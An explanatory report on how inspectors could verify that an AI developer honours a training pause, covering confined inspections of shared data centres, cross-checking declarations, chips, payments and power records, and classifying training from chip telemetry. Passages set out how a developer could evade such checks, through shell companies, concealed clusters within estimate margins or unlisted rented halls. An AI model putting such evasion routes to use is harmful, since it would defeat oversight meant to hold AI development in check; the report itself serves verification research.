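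The FBI has twice searched shared facilities and taken the equipment of customers who had no evident connection with the case. These were criminal seizures, much rougher than an inspection to verify a pause would be. But like an inspector, the agents had to find one customer's machines among many.

The Dallas searches of 2009 followed complaints by the telephone companies AT&T and Verizon that customers of the facilities had defrauded them. On 12 March, agents took about 220 servers from a company called Crydon, along with routers, switches, cabinets and power strips, according to the owner, as reported in Zetter (2009), *FBI Defends Disruptive Raids on Texas Data Centers*. On 2 April, they searched Core IP Networks, which leased its space from Telx in a building owned by Digital Realty Trust. They appear to have taken every server there, according to Miller (2009), *FBI Seizes Servers at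 Dallas Data Center*. About 50 businesses, reportedly including telephone companies, kept equipment at Core IP. In some parts of the country, the loss affected the service that tells emergency operators where a caller is.

One of the 50, Liquid Motors, managed stock lists for car dealers. It kept duplicate servers in case of failure, but they were in the same building, and the agents took all its servers and backup tapes (Zetter, 2009, *Company Caught in Texas Data Center Raid Loses Suit Against FBI*). Liquid Motors was not itself under investigation, but a court refused to order the return of its equipment after the agent in charge said that others might have used it for fraud.

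The FBI said in a Wired interview, cited by Data Center Knowledge, that the machines were connected, so evidence about one company might sit "on company B or C or D's equipment". The agent added in an affidavit that nobody could bring all the necessary manuals and tools to the site, and that a proper search needed a laboratory. Critics called the seizure indiscriminate, which was true for Liquid Motors, since the agents tested the names on the racks by taking everything. But they had grounds to distrust those names, and an inspector checking a pause would share that distrust. Prosecutors later charged nineteen people, according to *nineteen indicted in massive cybercrime conspiracy* (2010), and the Department of Justice (2010) alleged that the conspirators had used shell companies and false identities to hide who owned what.

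On 21 June 2011, FBI agents entered a facility in Reston, Virginia, to take the servers of one client of DigitalOne, a Swiss company that leased space there and had no staff on site. Each of the company's enclosures held a dozen or more thin servers leased to different customers. DigitalOne said that it had supplied the information needed to find the right servers, but that the agents removed whole enclosures, perhaps because they thought each was a single server (Kopytoff, 2011, *F.B.I. Seizes Web Servers, Knocking Sites Offline*).

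When the FBI raided the web hosting firm DigitalOne, at least 120 companies' websites went down and were still down 35 hours later, the firm's chief executive told the Los Angeles Times (*FBI raid of DigitalOne Web hosting firm knocks out sites of more than 100 companies*, 2011). One customer, the bookmarking service Pinboard, had a complete copy of its data on another server but was still offline for several hours and ran with reduced features for about four days, according to its *FAQ About The Recent FBI Raid* (2011).

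How much equipment the agents took is uncertain. DigitalOne first spoke of three enclosures, then told a customer that the agents had taken only one, containing 16 servers, according to an update to Daring Fireball's *The FBI Confiscated an Instapaper Server in an Unrelated Raid* (2011). According to a company statement in Schwartz (2011), *Are You Ready For An FBI Server Takedown?*, the agents sought three servers and took 59 others. Sixty-two servers would fill almost four enclosures of 16, so the figures conflict. The FBI declined to comment.

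DigitalOne said the 59 servers came back within 24 hours. The removal had also disturbed cables, other modules and the company's backup system, causing what it called "massive disruptions" for many clients. The seizure did not capture the data of one customer, the article-saving service Instapaper, because the agents left behind the separate storage enclosure that held its drives, Daring Fireball noted.

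An inspector checking compliance with a pause can avoid most of this by leaving all the equipment plugged in. The Virginia case also suggests that an inspection shouldn't start until an engineer is present who can identify each customer's slots, since neither the agents nor the absent host could do so that night.

### Managed access under the Chemical Weapons Convention

Diplomats faced a similar conflict when they negotiated the ban on chemical weapons. Governments wanted to be able to inspect any suspicious site in another country, but also to protect military and commercial secrets at their own sites. Under the resulting treaty, the *Chemical Weapons Convention*, one member state can demand a "challenge inspection" of a site in another. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the inspection, and the inspected state manages the inspectors' access under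 fixed rules.

The state that demands the inspection draws a perimeter around the site. The line must run at least ten metres outside any building and may not cut through an existing security enclosure. If the host objects, it has 24 hours from the inspectors' arrival in the country to propose another line, which must contain all of the original one. If the two sides still disagree 72 hours after the inspectors reach the site, the host's line becomes final. Whether or not it objects, the host must let the inspectors inside within 108 hours of their arrival in the country. The inspection may then last up to 84 hours, or longer if the host agrees.

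These rules do not transfer directly to a shared data centre, because a chemical perimeter surrounds whole buildings and a tenant's boundary usually runs through one. A data-centre inspection would depend more on the Convention's rules for inside the perimeter, which let the host remove papers from offices, cover sensitive equipment such as computers, log off computer systems and switch off displays. The host may also limit sample analysis to whether listed chemicals are present, and may ask the inspectors to choose a set number of buildings, or parts of a building, at random instead of seeing all of them.

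The limit on samples would suit a cloud operator especially well. A chemical company can show that a sample contains no nerve agent without revealing its recipe. Similarly, an operator could answer yes or no when asked whether a rack is assigned to the developer or one of its affiliates, without naming the rack's user.

A host that gives less than full access must make "every reasonable effort" to settle the concern by other means. For example, it might lift part of a cover or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. It may not use its right to protect secrets to hide a violation. The host must address the specific question the inspectors came to answer, whereas banks accept general assurances.

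The Convention's timetable is too slow for computing. Its deadlines allow up to 108 hours (four and a half days) between the inspectors' arrival and their entry, about two fifths of OpenAI's eleven-day pause. Chemical residues can outlast such a delay, but a training job can stop in seconds. Because evidence could also leave by road, the OPCW text requires the host to start recording vehicles leaving the site no later than 12 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country. The equivalent precaution for computing would be for the operator to preserve its scheduling and assignment records all the time, or at the latest from the moment it hears of a visit.

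According to OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), no member has requested a challenge inspection since the treaty took effect in 1997, though inspectors train for one. The same managed-access rules also apply to routine inspections of ordinary chemical plants, which are shorter and come with at least 120 hours' notice. Cooperative hosts can therefore use covers and restricted routes in routine inspections, but it is much less certain how these measures would work against a host determined to conceal something.

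The OPCW also warns that missing paperwork could delay its teams. As of May 2025, 51 of the 193 member states had not named the airport or other point of entry that inspectors should use. A data-centre operator could avoid a similar delay by giving a pool of inspectors badges and safety training in advance.

### Checking the building against its plans

Confining an inspector to a marked area works only if the plan that marks it is accurate. In nuclear inspections, a state that accepts full safeguards from the International Atomic Energy Agency must give the agency design information for each nuclear facility. Inspectors then walk through the plant with the drawings and look for rooms, pipes or openings that the drawings omit, since nuclear material could leave through them without passing a measuring point. They repeat the check during the plant's life because owners alter buildings.

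A data centre could get the same treatment. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between accounting for the use of known data centres and finding hidden ones. A concealed hall inside a known building would involve both problems, and a design check is a cheap way to look for one.

Such a hall is hard to hide because it must hold a lot of equipment to matter. Baker and colleagues focus on uses of thousands of chips over several months. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that several groups of around 5,000 chips could carry out a large training run together. Nvidia's GB200 racks hold 72 accelerators each and draw roughly 120 kilowatts, so 5,000 chips would need about 70 racks and more than 8 megawatts, before cooling. That requires heavy cables, large pipes and a sizeable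 room. The inspector can compare the building's outside measurements with the rooms on the plan, then follow the main power lines and cooling pipes to check that each ends in a room on the plan.

Comparing the building with its drawings disturbs neighbouring tenants very little, because the inspector examines walls, pipes and breakers rather than servers. The landlord can remove every tenant's name from the drawings, and the inspector can look at the whole building, not just the developer's part. But the check would miss a neighbour's rack that secretly runs the developer's workloads, because the rack would still match the drawings.

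### A visit, step by step

The following procedure combines these practices, though nobody appears to have tried it at an AI data centre. The example is set in the imaginary hall described earlier, with 120 racks for the developer, 70 for three neighbours and ten spares.

1. The parties agree on a floor plan. The landlord provides a scale drawing with every room and rack position. The operator marks the developer's racks and the spares, and labels the neighbours A, B and C. The plan can stay locked up at the site between visits, which the Convention also allows for sensitive drawings. On the first visit, and after any building work, the inspector checks it against the building.

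2. Staff prepare an escorted route. The operator covers the neighbours' nameplates and turns off nearby screens, but leaves the cables visible. The covers must not block the airflow, since an overheated server would interrupt a neighbour's service as surely as a seized one. An engineer from the operator accompanies the inspector, who touches nothing.

3. The inspector counts the developer's racks. There should be 120, with 8,640 chips. The engineer opens a few that the inspector picks on the spot, and the inspector compares the model and serial numbers with the operator's list. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors could also install cameras to make sure that declared chips do not leave the building. In a shared hall, the cameras should cover only the developer's rows and the route by which equipment leaves, so that they do not record the neighbours' staff at work.

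4. The inspector traces every cable that leaves the developer's area. Some will go to outside networks, some to storage and some to the management system. A thick bundle of fast links to B's racks would need an explanation, because chips in a training run exchange far more data than chips that merely answer users' questions. Scher and Thiergart propose using this difference by deliberately limiting the connections into and out of a group of, say, 128 chips, so that the group can serve a model but cannot efficiently join a larger run. In a cloud hall, the developer and its neighbours may be plugged into the same switches. The cables then reveal little, and the engineer has to display the settings that keep the developer's traffic apart.

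5. The inspector looks at some of the other 80 racks, chosen at random. At each one, the engineer shows the rack with its covers on, where its cables go, and the assignment record with the customer's name hidden. The record should confirm that the rack is not assigned to the developer or a known affiliate. How many racks to choose depends on how large a transfer the inspector wants to catch, which is a matter of sampling arithmetic. If B objects to a closer look, the operator might admit a single inspector or have B's own auditor confirm who controls the machines.

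6. The inspector writes a report about the developer alone. It gives the number of racks and chips, any cable without an explanation, and the number of neighbouring racks that the inspector checked. It also records any access that the operator refused, as a challenge-inspection report must. The operator may ask for confidential details to come out, but the inspection body decides.

Inspectors would have to report faster than the Chemical Weapons Convention requires. Under the Convention, they must deliver a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to their office, show the host a draft of the full report within 20 days of the inspection, and finish it within 30. During a short pause, only the preliminary report would arrive in time to be useful.

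Removing names may not protect the neighbours. If OpenAI and Anthropic were the only customers in a hall, OpenAI would know that "customer A" was Anthropic and could learn the size of its cluster from the report. The version that goes to the developer should omit the neighbours' totals. The inspector needs labels that stay the same from visit to visit to notice that customer B has suddenly doubled in size, but anyone else who saw them could follow the growth of B's business. The inspection body could keep the exact figures confidential and publish only whether it found an unexplained change.

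### How much a confined visit can prove

If everything checks out, the inspector can confirm that, on the day of the visit, the building had no unexplained halls, the developer's area contained the number and type of chips on the list, and the cables leaving that area went where the operator said they did. This is strong evidence in a cage or a separate hall, because the developer could add chips there only by physically bringing them in. In a cloud hall, it is mainly evidence that the operator's records matched the machines during the visit, and those records could change an hour later.

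An inspector whose visit is confined to one tenant can count the chips to learn how much capacity the developer could use to break its promise. The count doesn't show what the chips compute, so the inspector can't determine from such a visit whether the developer is breaking it.

The other weak point is the check on neighbouring customers, which shows only that a sample of their racks is not assigned to the developer or a known affiliate. Customer B could still be a shell company, like those alleged in the Dallas case, or a genuine company that has agreed to run the developer's work. Without B's name, the inspector cannot look into who owns it. The operator could let the inspector read the names on site and leave without a copy, but B would then have to trust the inspector not to disclose its name. The OPCW deals with the same worry by requiring its staff to sign secrecy agreements that bind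 them until five years after they leave the organisation.

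## How could inspectors establish the full list of sites?

Inspectors can only visit sites they know about, so they need a way to detect sites missing from the developer's inventory. For OpenAI or Anthropic, a missing site would probably be an ordinary data centre, known to the neighbours and the power company, where only the operator knows that the developer is a customer. Most research on hidden computing is about governments concealing buildings, so only part of it applies here.

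### What counts as the developer's capacity

Most of a developer's chips are easy to classify, because the developer rents them and decides what they run. Cloud-hosted inference, in which a cloud company itself sells access to the developer's models, is harder to classify. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic account for it differently. Anthropic books all the revenue as its own, pays for the computing, and gives the cloud company a share of the revenue. Before 2026, OpenAI booked only 20% of the revenue from Microsoft's sales and did not pay for the chips. Since the two companies renegotiated in April 2026, OpenAI has received no share of that revenue.

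Epoch follows each company's accounts, so its figure for Anthropic includes cloud-hosted inference and its figure for OpenAI probably doesn't. That makes sense for comparing businesses, but an inspector who did the same would list an Amazon rack running Claude and omit a Microsoft rack running GPT. At Epoch's upper figure of 25%, the inspector would omit about 435,000 H100-equivalents for OpenAI at the end of 2025. Cloud-hosted inference is nearer 10% of Anthropic's computing. Epoch based this estimate on the $360 million in revenue shares that Anthropic reportedly paid its cloud partners in 2025. If the partners kept 20% to 40% of each sale, they sold roughly $1 billion of Claude, or 20% to 25% of Anthropic's inference revenue. Inference used less than half of Anthropic's computing budget.

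A definition based on payment would miss chips that cost the developer nothing, as in the Microsoft case. One based on control would miss a contractor that runs experiments for the developer on its own machines. An inventory for a pause could instead cover every accelerator that meets at least one of these tests:

- The developer can direct what it runs, whether or not it is busy.
- It runs the developer's models for a cloud company's customers, unless they are models that anyone may download.
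- An affiliate or contractor uses it to train models, run experiments or produce training data for the developer.

The inventory should list cloud-hosted inference separately and record who can change what those chips run, since a contract amendment could give the developer that control. Inspectors should also track the developer's affiliates, because companies merge. SpaceX, which owns the developer SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), bought the coding company Cursor in 2026, and the two teams now develop models together. Epoch expects to count their chips as one fleet.

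Each entry also needs dates. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, with about 280,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. Google's lease of 110,000 chips from SpaceX was due to start in October. Even an honest inventory from April would have been wrong about Colossus by the summer. Inventories should therefore include chips that a developer has ordered but not received, with the expected delivery date.

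### Declarations from both sides of the contract

Inspectors would naturally start with the developer's own declaration. Baker and colleagues would require declarations from companies that own large clusters and from companies that use them, and would have inspectors check that these are correct and complete. Checking correctness is relatively easy, because an inspector can go to a listed site and count what is there. Checking completeness is harder, because a list can be accurate about every site it includes and still leave others out.

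An honest developer may also leave a site off its list. If its contract promises a number of connected chips by a certain date but gives no address, the operator may know the location better than the developer does. A declaration from the operator would fill that gap. A dishonest developer would also need the operator's help to hide a site, because the operator would have to leave it off its own list too.

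Operators can only name the customers they know. In the first quarter of 2026, one customer accounted for 45% of CoreWeave's revenue, and Epoch AI is almost certain that it was Microsoft. If Microsoft used some of the chips it rented from CoreWeave for OpenAI, CoreWeave would still be honest in listing Microsoft as the customer. The inspector would have to ask Microsoft who was using the chips, and then ask any further customer, until one of them named the company whose work was running.

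The inspector should ask every operator above a certain size, not just those the developer has named, to confirm in writing whether it serves the developer. A signed denial has some value because it makes the operator answerable if inspectors later find a site there. Baker and colleagues suggest that a cloud provider's failure to report a violation could count as a sign of complicity. But operators that have no agreement with the developer have no reason to reply, so a government would probably have to require them to.

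### Following the money

Computing on this scale is expensive enough to show up in a developer's payments. In late 2025, long contracts cost roughly $1.30 to $1.60 per H100-equivalent per hour, according to survey figures that Epoch cites. At those prices, 100,000 H100-equivalents would cost about $280 million to $350 million for 90 days. That is less than 1% of the $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on computing in 2026, so it would be hard to notice in an annual total, but it would stand out as a single payment to an unfamiliar supplier. An auditor should therefore start from the developer's bank records and check what each large payment bought, instead of adding up the invoices that the developer chooses to supply.

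Public filings give outsiders a much rougher view. Nvidia's annual report for the year to January 2026 mentions "one AI research and deployment company" whose cloud purchases contributed to "a meaningful amount" of its revenue. Epoch takes this to be OpenAI, which describes itself in those words. CoreWeave reported that only two customers each made up more than 10% of its $2 billion revenue in the first quarter of 2026. Meta was probably neither of them, so Epoch inferred that it was spending at most about $800 million a year with CoreWeave.

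None of these filings lists the sites where a particular developer's work runs. They also combine figures that an inspector would want separately. SpaceX reports "infrastructure and cloud computing" as one item, so Epoch could only estimate that SpaceXAI probably had between 30,000 and 120,000 H100-equivalents outside its own Colossus sites at the end of 2025.

Even complete bank records can miss a site. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists shell companies as the obvious way to evade financial monitoring. A developer could also pay an operator in shares or in access to its models. When Microsoft runs inference for OpenAI's models in its own cloud, OpenAI makes no payment for an auditor to find.

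### Following the chips

Inspectors could also count the chips that manufacturers have made and ask where each one went. Scher and Thiergart prefer this to searching for buildings, because there are tens of thousands of data centres but fewer than 20 plants that make the most advanced AI chips. They propose a registry in which every owner records how many chips it has and where, and updates the entry when it sells or moves them. Inspectors would then visit declared sites and look for a random sample of the registered chips. In 2024 they knew of no central record of the millions of chips already in use.

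Researchers have since reconstructed part of such a record from public information. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that Epoch traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and the rest to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, leaving around a million, which they treat as a rough ceiling on the largest possible hidden cluster. Epoch's sales data come from financial reports and analysts' estimates (The Decoder, *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*), so manufacturers' delivery records should be far more precise.

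A registry that lists only the owner of each chip doesn't show which chips a developer rents. An entry that assigns 300,000 chips to Oracle, for example, does not show how many of them OpenAI uses. The registry would also need a field for the tenant, which the operator would have to keep up to date. Even without that field, inspectors could compare the operator's total with the number of chips its declared customers use. If Nvidia delivered 300,000 chips to an operator whose declared customers account for 260,000, the operator must explain the remaining 40,000.

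Some of the difference will have innocent explanations. Chips may be sitting in boxes or waiting for power, and Epoch allows half a quarter to two quarters between a recorded sale and the chips starting work. Early in 2025, overheating racks reportedly delayed many installations of Nvidia's GB200 chips by months. Chips may also pass through a server manufacturer or a reseller, where the record of their movements can be lost. If chips could report their own location, the registry would depend less on what owners declared.

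*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, would have national authorities compare declared clusters with chip distribution records. Wasil and colleagues would add customs data to find regions that import many more chips than their declared sites need. This method would miss chips made and used in the same country, and chips imported before anyone was checking.

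### Looking for the buildings

Power companies know which customers draw large amounts of electricity day and night. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts, and its demand is much steadier than that of an office or a shop. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above that size, which probably leaves out many. Smelters, paper mills and hospitals also run around the clock. So do cryptocurrency mines. The US government has identified 137 of them in the United States, with a combined capacity of about 10,275 megawatts. Power records therefore give an inspector a list of buildings to investigate. *An International Agreement* considers sending inspectors to every aluminium smelter to make sure nobody has converted one into a data centre.

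A site with its own generators may not appear in the grid's records, and Wasil and colleagues suggest that a violator could put a data centre inside a power station. In a colocation building, the electricity company may send the landlord a single bill covering dozens of tenants. Even when a building has one user, power demand gives only a rough idea of the number of chips, because data centres typically draw only 60% to 80% of their capacity on average, according to Epoch AI.

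Satellite images work better for very large sites. Epoch AI, a research group without legal powers, finds candidates through company announcements, news reports, databases and social media. It then measures the chillers and cooling towers in the images to estimate how much heat they can remove, and therefore how much power the computers can use. It checks the result against permits and company statements. In November 2025 it covered 13 American sites with about 15% of the world's AI computing. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, by September 2026 it covered 86 sites with an estimated 44%, so more than half was still missing.

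Inspectors could identify large sites by their cooling towers, which make economic sense only above about 5 to 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that a 10-megawatt cluster would fit in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of them beside a small building would be unusual. But a 1-megawatt cluster can use the same air-cooled equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100-equivalents fit in a shipping container.

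Joshua Clymer's image classifier, a program that judges from satellite photographs whether a building is a data centre, shows the same pattern. It found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten base their detection threshold of 10,000 H100-equivalents on this one analysis, and acknowledge that intelligence agencies might do better. They believe nobody can rule out an actively hidden cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though one at the upper end would be difficult to hide.

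Satellite images can't show who rents the chips inside a data centre, and permits usually name the owner or the builder, who may have no direct contract with the tenant. These methods are most useful for catching an operator that has left a whole building off its list. Scher and Thiergart think monitoring data centres may be enough for domestic regulation, where they expect companies to be less capable of deception than states.

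### People who know about a site

Large clusters need many people to build and run them, any of whom might tell inspectors about an undeclared site. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, not including the Microsoft staff who supported its training. The researchers recommend regular private meetings between inspectors and employees, so that no one is singled out by asking to speak to an inspector. Governments can also pay for information. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their reports. According to Wasil and colleagues, three people who exposed misuse of customers' money at the investment bank Merrill Lynch shared $83 million after a $415 million settlement in 2016.

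At a rented site, knowledge about a cluster is split between the developer's staff and the people who work in the building. An engineer at the developer may know that a job ran on a cluster with an unfamiliar name, but not where that cluster is. A technician in the building knows the racks but may not know which customer uses them. A reporting scheme should therefore be open to the staff of operators, landlords and contractors as well as the developer, and should accept incomplete information. The inspection body could then match the cluster's name to the address.

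A developer could limit whistleblowing by telling only a few loyal people about a site. Baker and colleagues also expect AI systems to take over more of the engineering, leaving fewer people who could report anything. A lack of reports therefore doesn't show that there are no undisclosed sites.

### How to match the lists

No single source is complete, so the inspector has to compare several. This works best if each party submits its list before seeing anyone else's. If Oracle copied its declaration from a spreadsheet OpenAI had sent, the two lists would match even if OpenAI had left out a site.

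The inspector first puts the records into a common format, with one row for each block of chips: the address, hall, type and number of chips, start and end dates, operator, contracting customer and final user. Contract numbers link most of the developer's rows to the operators'. Addresses and dates link others, and serial numbers can settle doubtful cases. The inspector then compares these rows with payments, chip deliveries and power readings, which come in different units and will never match exactly. The table lists some mismatches an inspector might find.

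| Mismatch | Possible innocent reason | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| An operator lists a site that the developer does not | The operator moved the chips after the contract was signed | The operator's record of the move and the developer's login records |
| The developer paid a supplier that appears on neither list | A deposit for later delivery, or a purchase of ordinary servers | The order and delivery documents |
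| An operator received more chips than its customers' shares account for | Spares, or chips awaiting installation | A count of the warehouse and the idle racks |
| A building uses more power than its declared chips need | Other tenants, or inefficient cooling | The landlord's separate meter for each hall |
| An employee names a site that is on no list | A cancelled plan or an old test site | A visit |

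Comparing lists can also give a rough idea of how many sites are missing from all of them. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking some, releasing them, and checking what share of a second catch is marked. Suppose the operators declare 50 sites for a developer, and an auditor working only from bank payments finds 20, of which 19 are on the operators' list. This suggests that the operators declared about 95% of the sites and that the total is about 53 (50 divided by 0.95). The estimate assumes that a site missing from one list is no more likely than any other to be missing from the second. A developer that concealed a site would try to keep it off both, so the method is better at detecting accidental omissions than deliberate ones.

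### How close outsiders can get: OpenAI at the end of 2025

Epoch AI found that OpenAI is the only frontier developer that has published its computing capacity over time in units of power. This makes OpenAI the best case for testing what outsiders can establish. It reported a capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025.

To convert the 1.9 gigawatts into a number of chips, Epoch AI needed to know which chips OpenAI was using, because newer ones do more work with the same power. A megawatt can run about 690 H100s, counting the rest of the server and related equipment, or enough of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips to equal about 1,210 H100s. Epoch assumed that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling, after a delay for installation. It ran the calculation many times with different values for each uncertain quantity. The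 median result was 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million.

Epoch also made an estimate from OpenAI's reported cloud spending, which was $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Spending grew during each year, so Epoch estimated OpenAI's spending rate at the end of December and divided it by the price of renting an H100-equivalent. This gave 1.64 million H100-equivalents, with an interval of 1.14 to 2.41 million.

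The closeness of the two medians is encouraging because power and spending are different kinds of evidence. But OpenAI supplied the power figure, so any site it left out would also be missing from the power estimate. The methods agreed less well for the end of 2024, when the spending estimate was 506,000 and the power estimate was 384,000.

Anthropic's capacity is harder to estimate because the company has published no comparable figure. Epoch relied mainly on an OpenAI memo to investors, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI is a competitor, so its figure may be biased. Anthropic then had about three quarters of OpenAI's capacity measured by power, but its reported cloud spending for the year was only 42% of OpenAI's. Epoch's explanations include cheaper chips and growth concentrated late in the year.

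The median estimate of Anthropic's computing capacity is 1.19 million H100-equivalents, of which 500,000 to 700,000 can be traced to Amazon's campuses in Indiana and Mississippi. This evidence doesn't show where the rest, roughly half of the estimated total, is located.

### What could fit inside the margin of error

Epoch's power-based interval for OpenAI's capacity is 940,000 H100-equivalents wide. If OpenAI declared 1.7 million and concealed another 100,000, the declared and true totals would both fall well within each of Epoch's two intervals. Epoch's two medians also differ by about 100,000.

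A cluster of that size could do a great deal during a pause. If the chips averaged 40% of the H100's peak of 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, the total would be:

100,000 × (1.979 × 10^15) × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 6 × 10^26 operations

In September 2025, Epoch estimated that xAI had used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4, then one of the largest known training runs. The concealed cluster could therefore match that run within three months, assuming it sustained 40% of its peak 8-bit speed, which would take skilled engineering. With 16-bit numbers, which developers have long used for training, an H100 runs at about half the speed, so the same run would take roughly 150 days. Better algorithms would reduce the time needed to match Grok 4's abilities. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level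 of ability falls by about two thirds each year.

The smallest missing site that would matter depends on what the developer has promised. The proposed limits on training runs that Koopmanschap and Barten compare range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents is about the smallest that satellites reliably detect. At the same speed as above, it would reach the lowest limit in 35 hours and the highest in four years.

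An inspector can therefore use outside estimates to test a declaration, but not to prove it complete. If OpenAI had declared 800,000 H100-equivalents for the end of 2025, both methods would have shown that something was wrong. To find 100,000 missing H100-equivalents, the inspector would need private records to replace Epoch's assumptions with measurements.

| What Epoch AI has to estimate | How uncertain it is | Private record that would replace the estimate |
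|---|---|---|
| The exact figure behind OpenAI's rounded 1.9 gigawatts | Up to 50 megawatts either way, or about 45,000 H100-equivalents | A schedule of contracted capacity at each site |
| Whether the figure covers only computing equipment or also cooling | If it includes cooling, the computing share is smaller by a factor of 1.1 to 1.7 | Separate meter readings for computers and cooling |
| The mix of older and newer chips | Depends on an installation delay of half a quarter to two quarters | Delivery and acceptance records for each chip type |
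| Power used by related equipment | Adds between nothing and 35% to the servers' own use | Power readings from the racks |
| The price that OpenAI pays per chip-hour | Estimated from market prices | Contracts and itemised invoices |

The schedules and delivery records would be the most valuable, since they provide a count and addresses rather than an estimate. OpenAI and its operators should already have most of these documents, because each side needs to check that it is getting what it paid for. An inspector could compare them without publishing prices or the size of any site. But records from known suppliers can't reveal an unknown one, so the inspector would still need bank records, chip makers' delivery records and written answers from operators that the developer never mentioned.

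### How nuclear inspectors began to look for undeclared sites

Nuclear inspectors learned in Iraq that checking declared material was not enough. For years, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had concentrated on verifying the nuclear material that states reported. After the 1991 Gulf War, it discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret weapons programme, partly at Tuwaitha, where undeclared work took place in buildings near the ones its inspectors regularly visited to check declared material. An inspector at a colocation campus could similarly miss undeclared computing by examining the listed hall and never asking about the next one.

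In 1997 the agency's board approved a model agreement called the Additional Protocol, which states can adopt to give inspectors more information and access. A state that adopts it describes every building on its nuclear sites and reports related research and the manufacture and export of certain equipment. The agency can compare one country's exports with another's imports, much as an AI inspector could compare Nvidia's deliveries with an operator's declared chips. The agency's inspectors can visit on 24 hours' notice, or sometimes two hours' if they are already at the site. Wasil and colleagues note that the agency also uses satellite images to assess states' reports and plan inspections.

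The Protocol also allows inspectors to wipe surfaces and test the cloths for traces of uranium or plutonium, which can reveal past work after the equipment has gone. Computing leaves no such residue. A developer could use a rented hall for 90 days, delete its files and return the chips, and the next tenant would find nothing unusual about them. The lasting evidence would be the operator's records, the payments and the staff's memories.

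Baker and colleagues point out that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. Governments passed on those tips because they cared whether a rival was building a bomb. If OpenAI voluntarily promised to pause, no government would necessarily be looking for a site it had left off its list, so inspectors might not get this kind of help.

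## What can be learned about a tenant's workload without reading its data?

An inspector who has counted a developer's chips still has to find out whether the chips are being used to train a model or serve customers. Reading the developer's code and data would answer this, but it would also expose trade secrets and users' conversations. Researchers have instead looked for signs of training outside the software, in electric current, chip activity and network traffic. This is usually called workload classification.

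### How training differs from inference

Training repeats one step many thousands of times. Each step starts with a forward pass, in which the model processes a batch of examples. In the backward pass, the software then calculates gradients, which show how each parameter should change to reduce the errors. A program called the optimiser uses the gradients to update the parameters. Inference needs only the forward pass. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) point out in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that the backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training on a text uses roughly three times as much energy as only processing it.

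Large training runs also make power draw and network traffic rise and fall about once a second. Many copies of the model work on different examples at once, and the machines must combine their gradients before the next step. The chips draw less power during this exchange.

Inference is harder to characterise because it involves two kinds of work. Reading a prompt keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy, much as training does. Generating the answer, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, leaves those units waiting for data from memory. Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 deliberately difficult test cases that involved no training, and in 101 of them the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic fell within training's usual range. A single reading of how hard a chip is working is therefore weak evidence of its workload, and classifiers have to track how several readings change over time.

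### What an operator already records

Cloud operators collect much of the information an inspector would use, because it helps them bill customers, improve their service and catch fraud. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists chip-hours, accelerator types, network layout, power draw and bandwidth use, and rates this kind of monitoring as ready to use. The table shows what an inspector could infer from each signal.

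| Signal | What it can suggest | Other possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and hours booked | The largest run the tenant could carry out | A reserve for busy periods |
| Activity of the chips and their memory | Whether the chips are busy, and with what pattern of work | Long prompts can look like training |
| Power draw | Steady heavy use, or the rhythm of a training run | Scientific simulation, or several tenants on one feed |
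| Traffic between machines | Exchange of gradients | Loading a model or copying files |
| Traffic leaving the site | Answers going to users | Backups and downloads |

Traffic leaving the site is the weakest of these signals. Gradient exchange stays on the internal network, as Koopmanschap and Barten note, and datasets and saved models cross the outside connection only occasionally. Inspectors would still have reason to ask about a busy hall that sends almost nothing to users, since a customer service has to send its answers to customers.

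Ansari cites earlier work in which classifiers identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but the customers in that work had no reason to hide anything. In April 2026 he wrote that nobody had systematically tested such classifiers on workloads that were deliberately disguised, though several researchers have done so since.

### The chips' own readings

Nvidia's chips report basic measurements such as power, temperature, clock speed and memory use without slowing the work. Rahman and Tajdari collected nine of these readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, a recent data-centre chip. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and the other 185 included scientific computing, video processing, cryptocurrency mining and idle chips. Rahman and Tajdari then used a random forest, a program that takes a vote among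 many decision trees, to classify the readings in 30-second windows.

The program classified 98.2% of the windows correctly. It recognised 98.9% of the training and mistook 3.06% of the other work for training.

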